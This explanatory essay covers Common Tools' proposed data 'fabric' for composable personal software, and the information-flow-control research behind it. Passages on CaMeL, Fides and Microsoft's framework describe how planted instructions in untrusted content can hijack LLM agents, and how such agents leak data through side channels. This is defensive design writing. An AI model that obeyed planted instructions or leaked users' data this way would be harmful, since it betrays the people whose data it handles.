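Under the basic rule, restrictions only accumulate and trust only falls. If an assistant reads someone's email, bank statements and medical records in the morning, everything it produces that afternoon, even a shopping list, carries the restrictions of all three. Eventually its output may be too restricted to send anywhere.

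LLMs make this worse because any word in the input can affect any word in the output. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, calls the result "taint explosion". The lab proposes measuring how strongly each input passage influenced the output, so that a system could ignore restrictions from passages that had little effect. It is hard to decide how little influence is safe to ignore, because a single yes or no can reveal a diagnosis.

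Other researchers limit what the LLM sees. They didn't test Common Tools, but their designs address the same problem. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind created CaMeL in 2025. According to wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, one LLM writes a program from the user's request, and another, which can't use any tools, reads untrusted material such as web pages. Ordinary software runs the program and checks the permissions on every value. A planted instruction might make the reading model return a false date, but it can't add a step that emails the date to someone. This works best when the steps can be planned in advance, so it is less suited to a request such as "do whatever the school's email asks".

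*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents a similar system called Fides, which tracks both confidentiality and trust. It can also hide selected information from the LLM that chooses the agent's actions, so that one untrusted email doesn't lower the trust level of everything that follows. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of this approach in the company's Agent Framework for developers, which labels content as trusted or untrusted and, separately, as public or private. The family would need finer distinctions, because the party's organiser may need to know about the nut allergy while the tool's author does not.

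*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports the most encouraging speed figures, though for databases rather than conversations. In one example, an agent copies a user's receipts into a table of business expenses, under a policy that no more than half the cost of a meal may count. Passant, the software that enforces the policies, rewrites the agent's database query to include the check, so a row claiming the full cost of a steak dinner never enters the table. Passant added approximately 0 percent to running time across five database systems. The older way to get such detail is to record the full origin of every result, which can slow queries by anything from 20 percent to 10,000 times. On 13 standard test queries, Passant was correct and far faster than LLMs asked to check the same policies.

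These results show that detailed tracking can add little overhead when the exact calculation behind each result is known. A database can identify the receipts behind a total, but nobody can say for certain which data led an LLM to write a particular sentence. Summers also covers only one query at a time, and leaves to later work policies for a whole series of agent actions, such as the dozens an agent may take to plan a holiday.

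### Who writes the release rules?

Someone has to decide on each useful exception. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the email contains, whether the goal is to remove sensitive messages or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work or personal use. Handwritten rules were good enough for software that did a few things in a few settings, but an agent can do far more. The paper proposes generating a policy for each task, in a form a person can check. An LLM could still write a bad policy, although it would be harder to manipulate if it wrote the policy before reading anything untrusted.

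The system could instead ask the user each time. Microsoft warns that constant requests for approval make people less vigilant and remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Komoroske hopes to avoid many of these requests by making parts of the screen trustworthy. If the system can verify that a button does what its label says, it can treat pressing "share with Sam" as consent. This would work well for things people do themselves, but it helps less when an agent is working in the background, since there is no button to press.

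The history of information flow control gives some reason for doubt. *Static Information Flow Control Made Simple* (2022) observes that the technique has seen little use despite its wide applicability, because programmers have to reason about complicated systems of labels. Komoroske mentions one exception, Facebook, which uses it to manage privacy inside its own systems, but Facebook can employ specialists to write the policies. His plan needs LLMs, experts or default settings to supply policies for everyone else. Shared defaults would be the most practical option for common cases such as weather requests, although whoever wrote them would gain considerable influence over other people's data.

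### Mistakes and leaks that the rules permit

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule. Komoroske told Every about a journalist who asked an agent to find cheap eggs and logged it in to a grocery delivery service. The agent bought expensive eggs. There was no attacker, the user's request was trusted, and the shop was meant to receive the order. Flow control would have helped only if purchases had needed separate approval.

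In the April 2026 notes, Komoroske wrote that agents usually misbehave because they are naive, and that prompt injection is a less common danger. This weakens the case for treating flow control as the main safeguard. Flow control still limits the damage from some mistakes, because a blocked channel stays blocked whether the LLM makes an error or is under attack. But the family's dietary tool could overlook the nuts in a birthday cake even if every piece of data went where it should.

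Data can also escape through side channels, which reveal information through something other than a message's content. Suppose the travel planner requests a forecast only when the calendar contains a hospital appointment. Even if each request contains only an approved city name, the weather company could learn about the appointments from the timing. Fides allows some risk of this kind by letting confidential data influence which action an agent takes next, since forbidding that would rule out many useful tasks. A system could hide the timing by requesting forecasts for the same list of cities every morning, whether or not anyone was travelling. This would be practical for weather forecasts but not for restaurant bookings.

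## What has been built, and how does it use software and context?

Common Tools has published working code, but as of December 2026 it does not seem to have launched a product for the general public. The code is in a GitHub repository called "labs", and programmers can use it to write small tools and run them on a server. The company's funding and number of users are unclear. In *Bits and Bobs 1/12/26*, Komoroske (2026) imagines an open ecosystem that one company starts, and writes that people should bet on the ecosystem, not the company.

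The best guide to how the system works is a set of instructions that the project wrote for coding agents, which has been copied to websites that list agent skills. Killer-Skills' *ct* reproduces the command-line guide as of March 2026. Developers can run the servers on their own computers or connect to a hosted server called "toolshed". Toolshed's address is on a private network, so outsiders can try the code but can't simply sign up for an account. Outside interest looks small so far. According to skills.sh's *pattern-debug* (2026), 37 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked) the repository.

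The project's terminology keeps changing. An older guide, Playbooks' *ct skill*, calls programs "recipes" and running copies of them "charms". By March 2026 the terms were "patterns" and "pieces". The command-line tool's name has changed from "ct" to "cf", presumably for Common Fabric, a name that already appears in the older guide.

### Patterns, pieces and cells

A pattern is a module that transforms data and displays an interface for it, as Vibe Index's *pattern-dev* explains. Developers write patterns in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that lets them declare what kind of data each part of a program accepts and returns. Running a pattern creates a piece, which has its own data and ID. For example, two families who run the same meal checker use the same pattern, but each has its own piece.

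The data is stored in cells that work much like those in a spreadsheet. The system is reactive, meaning that when one value changes, it recalculates whatever depends on it. This doesn't happen automatically when developers change data from the command line. In the guide's example, after editing a list of expenses, they have to run a separate "step" command to update the total.

### From a request to two linked tools

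Suppose the parents of the two children with dietary restrictions ask for their meal checker. In the project's workflow, a coding agent first writes a plan, which is two or three sentences long for something this simple. Another agent then writes just enough code to display something. The code might declare its input as the foods each child must avoid and a list of events, each with a date and a menu. Its output might be a list of meals to discuss with the organiser.

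The agent runs this sketch, checks that it works, and adds the next feature. Before the first deployment, a "critic" agent running on a small, fast model checks the code for violations of the project's coding rules. The developer then deploys the pattern with the "new" command, which creates a piece and returns its ID. For later changes, the developer uses "setsrc" to replace the code in the existing piece, because running "new" again would give the family a second meal checker.

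Suppose a parent at another school has written a snack planner that takes a list of problem meals and produces a shopping list of substitutes. If its input has the same type as the checker's output, the family can link the two tools, even if neither author knows the other's tool exists. When the party moves to another week, the checker's list changes and the shopping list updates to match.

The older guide lists linking data between running pieces as one use of the tool. Developers can also combine patterns inside one program. In skills.sh's *pattern-implement* (2026), they write the smallest patterns first, then larger ones that contain them, and finally a main pattern that combines them all. "Recombinable" therefore has a fairly precise meaning here: one pattern's declared output can serve as another's declared input.

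A link between two tools can be wrong even when their types match. If the checker outputs a plain list of dishes to avoid, and someone links it to a planner that takes a plain list of dishes to cook, the types match but the planner puts peanuts on the shopping list. An LLM could check for such mistakes by reading both tools' descriptions, but it would sometimes be wrong.

Sending changes back is harder still. A parent who corrects the party's date in the shopping list probably wants the calendar to change too. Komoroske (2025) writes in *Bits and Bobs 1/22/25* (from December 2025, despite its title) that one-way transformations of data are easy and two-way ones are extremely hard. His solution is to show the first tool's controls inside the second, so that the parent edits the original event and the data still flows in only one direction.

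### Malleable software

Geoffrey Litt, the researcher who compared AI coding to a sous chef in a food court, has worked on similar problems with colleagues at the research lab Ink & Switch. They call software that its users can reshape "malleable". Their 2022 prototype, Potluck, let people start with a text note, such as a recipe, and gradually add small computations, like one that scales the ingredients for more guests.

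An earlier project, Cambria, tried to solve the two-way problem that Komoroske would rather avoid. It translated between tools that store the same information differently. For example, one to-do list may record only whether a task is done, while another also has an "in progress" status. A translator can pass edits both ways, but the simpler list has to record "in progress" as "not done", so some information is lost.

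Both groups want small tools that work on shared data instead of apps that each keep their own, but they expect different people to make the tools. Litt and his colleagues want people to be able to move gradually from using software to changing it, and their prototypes mostly suit people who work alone or with others they trust. Komoroske expects that most people will never start changing their software, so his plan depends much more on running strangers' code safely.

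### How much of the security design exists?

The developer guides cover little of that security design. They describe identity keys, which most operations require, and named "spaces" where developers place their pieces. The type checker they describe does ordinary TypeScript checking, not the privacy checking that contextual flow control would need.

The guides do not mention privacy labels, rules for releasing data or remote attestation. This is only weak evidence that they are missing, since someone writing a pattern may not need to know about the protections underneath it. The repository also has a folder of specifications, which skills.sh's *knowledge-base* (2026) ranks as the highest authority when documents conflict. These protections may already be in working code, or they may be only specified or still to come, in which case they do not yet protect users' data.

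The guide's setup for local testing is not for private data, because developers derive a key from the phrase "implicit trust" and anyone who reads the guide can derive the same key. This is a normal shortcut on a test machine, and the guide gives a separate command for generating a random key to use with a production server.

In the January notes, Komoroske divides systems into three security tiers. Systems in the weakest tier, where he puts Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, are trivial to attack. Those in the middle tier, such as systems with sandboxes, are hard to break by accident but still depend on the code not being malicious. The strongest systems withstand even malicious users, which he says takes time to achieve. The family needs something close to the top tier before they can run a stranger's meal checker on medical details.

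Common Tools also can't rely on moving existing apps into the fabric. Komoroske explains that tracking data through a program requires software written for that purpose, and that most apps are one large block that the system can't inspect. He thinks this made such tracking impractical until LLMs made rewriting software cheap. If he is right, Common Tools uses small patterns partly for security.

### A layer across services

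Many companies are adding AI assistants to their own products. Komoroske expects these assistants to lose to a layer that works across all of a person's services. In April 2026 Komoroske argued that such companies are not AI experts and that each sees only part of a person's context. This argument is strong against a company that only makes calendars, but much weaker against Google or Microsoft, which have email, calendars, documents and many AI researchers.

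Komoroske would accept less polished software if it were better connected. He would rather build "a really basic" shopping list that fits into someone's life than a perfect one that stands alone. One of his examples is a list that sorts itself by aisle when its owner walks into the shop. The sorting is easy to program, but the tool needs the person's location and the shop's layout.

The layer could also let companies offer personal services without collecting personal data. Komoroske imagines a furniture shop's recommendation tool that asks for a photo of the living room, private Pinterest boards and the customer's salary. Few people would share these before seeing whether the recommendations were good. In his version, the tool runs in the customer's own fabric with no network access, so the customer sees the results and the shop receives nothing. The customer can remove the salary and see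 whether the suggestions get worse. If the customer bought a sofa, the shop would learn only what any shop learns from a sale.

### Why a longer conversation is not enough

Even with access to everything, the system has to choose what to give the LLM. An agent is a series of separate calls to a model. It seems continuous because each call includes the conversation so far. If every turn adds 1,000 words, the hundredth call contains 100,000 words, and the hundred calls together contain about five million. Providers can reduce the cost by caching the repeated text, but the conversation may still outgrow what the model can process at once.

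Developers have responded by giving parts of the work to sub-agents. Komoroske thinks this leads logically to many small calls, each with its own context, whose results build up in a "growing graph" of data. In the fabric, the meal checker's call would need the menus and the allergy list but not last month's discussion of the mortgage. Separating contexts this way would also keep privacy restrictions from accumulating.

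Running out of room for context is a less pressing problem than it was. In *Bits and Bobs 4/13/26*, Komoroske (2026) says LLMs have "millions of tokens of active context" (a token is a word or part of one). But most of a long conversation is still irrelevant to the next task, and other people's tools can't easily build on the conversation.

Mistakes in saved context persist. Komoroske describes how one small error in an LLM's store of knowledge leads to others until the whole store becomes incoherent. If the fabric records the wrong child as having the nut allergy, the checker, the snack planner and every later tool will start from that mistake. He suggests having agents criticise each other's work, but agents that share the same wrong record may well agree, so a parent would still have to check the most important facts.

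### Leaving data in the fabric

Because the fabric would write its results back to existing services, people would not have to move their data right away. Komoroske suggests that over time they might leave their data in the fabric and use the original services less.

Komoroske expects those services to resist. The note-taking company Granola locks even the database on a user's own computer, which he sees as a preview of "Silo Wars". He thinks Google may be easier to leave than it looks, because an LLM could sort through a bulk export of someone's account. The Gmail address would be the hardest thing to give up, since the person would have to change it at thousands of other services.

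Shared records are harder to move than private ones because, as Komoroske points out in the January notes, everyone who relies on a system of record has to use the same system. The parents could keep their allergy list in the fabric, but the school decides where to keep its calendar. For much of family life, the fabric would therefore remain a layer over other services, which could cut off its access.

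### How one person's work could help the next

In the April notes, Komoroske describes Jesse Genet, a home-schooling mother without a traditional technical background who runs her household with five customised agents. When a podcast host asked how he could use what she had built, the answer was "you can't, and shouldn't", because it was too specific to her and too hard to set up. Komoroske wants work like hers to make things easier for those who come after. He says the alternative, in which everyone builds their own tools, "has never worked and will never work".

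Trust limits how far such work can spread today. Komoroske guesses that a motivated stranger's app reaches two to five people who know its author well enough to run it. If nobody had to trust the author, he thinks the number could be 100 or even 1,000. Safety is only part of the difficulty, since Genet's agents would still be too specific to her household even if they were perfectly safe.

Komoroske estimates that half of people's attempts to write software with an LLM fail, and he wants the successes to go into a common pool. He also asks how much of Claude Code's output is basically the same as code it has already written for someone else. An open ecosystem would benefit from keeping and reusing that code, whereas Anthropic earns more if every customer pays to generate it again.

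But Komoroske's January notes also give reasons why people might not share software. Programmers used to share libraries, which are packages of reusable code, because writing them was hard. He writes that someone who can produce ten libraries in a day has little reason to publish them, because maintaining them would take far longer than writing them. Others may prefer to generate their own version anyway. To overcome this, the fabric would have to make sharing nearly effortless and make finding a suitable tool easier than asking an LLM for a new one.

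### Signals from the crowd

Komoroske compares the apps on a phone to Yahoo's early web directory, which people compiled by hand. Google did better partly by counting links that people had already made for their own reasons. He wants something similar for software, a "swarm sifting sort" in which anonymous signals from many users identify the useful tools. If 1,000 families try each of two meal checkers, and 700 keep the first while 100 keep the second, the fabric could recommend the first without revealing anything about a particular family.

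The same signals could show what to build next. Komoroske recommends giving users an "escape hatch", a difficult way to do things that the product does not yet support. The makers then look at what many people use it for and build an easier way to do that. Most companies can observe this use directly, but a company that can't see its users' data would have to rely on counts, and the fabric would need a rule for releasing even those.

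Counts work badly for software with very few users, which is the kind Komoroske most wants to make possible. A count from three families might also reveal what one of them did. Fake users can inflate the counts, and Komoroske has noticed how easily bots create the appearance of momentum on Twitter. People may also keep a tool because it looks good, so a meal checker that overlooks nuts could have excellent figures until a child became ill.

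### Toys, liabilities and repairs

At the start of 2026 Komoroske wrote that all "vibecoded" software, which people make by telling an LLM what they want, was still a toy. By late April he had found an exception, an app that a small nanny-placement service was using to handle its searches and contracts. It was made in Lovable, a product that builds apps from descriptions, and Komoroske thought it worked significantly better than whatever the business would otherwise have used. Such apps lack the protections he wants to build, and he would still not trust one with sensitive information, because its code might be careless or malicious.

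He also worries that Claude Code makes building software so easy that people never learn how the code works, and then get stuck when they have to fix it. Komoroske believes small patterns would reduce the problem, because each contains little code and the interesting behaviour comes from the connections between them. Small patterns are easier to read, but mistakes can also occur in the connections, as with the peanuts on the shopping list, and reading either pattern alone would not reveal them.

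"Code is a liability," Komoroske (2026) wrote in *Bits and Bobs 6/8/26*. Somebody has to keep a shared tool working after its author loses interest. If the football club changes how it lists events, the meal checker may stop reading them. In the April notes, Komoroske is relaxed about such breakage because an LLM can quickly repair the code. That works when the tool visibly fails, but if it reads every menu as blank and flags nothing, neither the parents nor any other family using the pattern will have a reason to ask for a repair.
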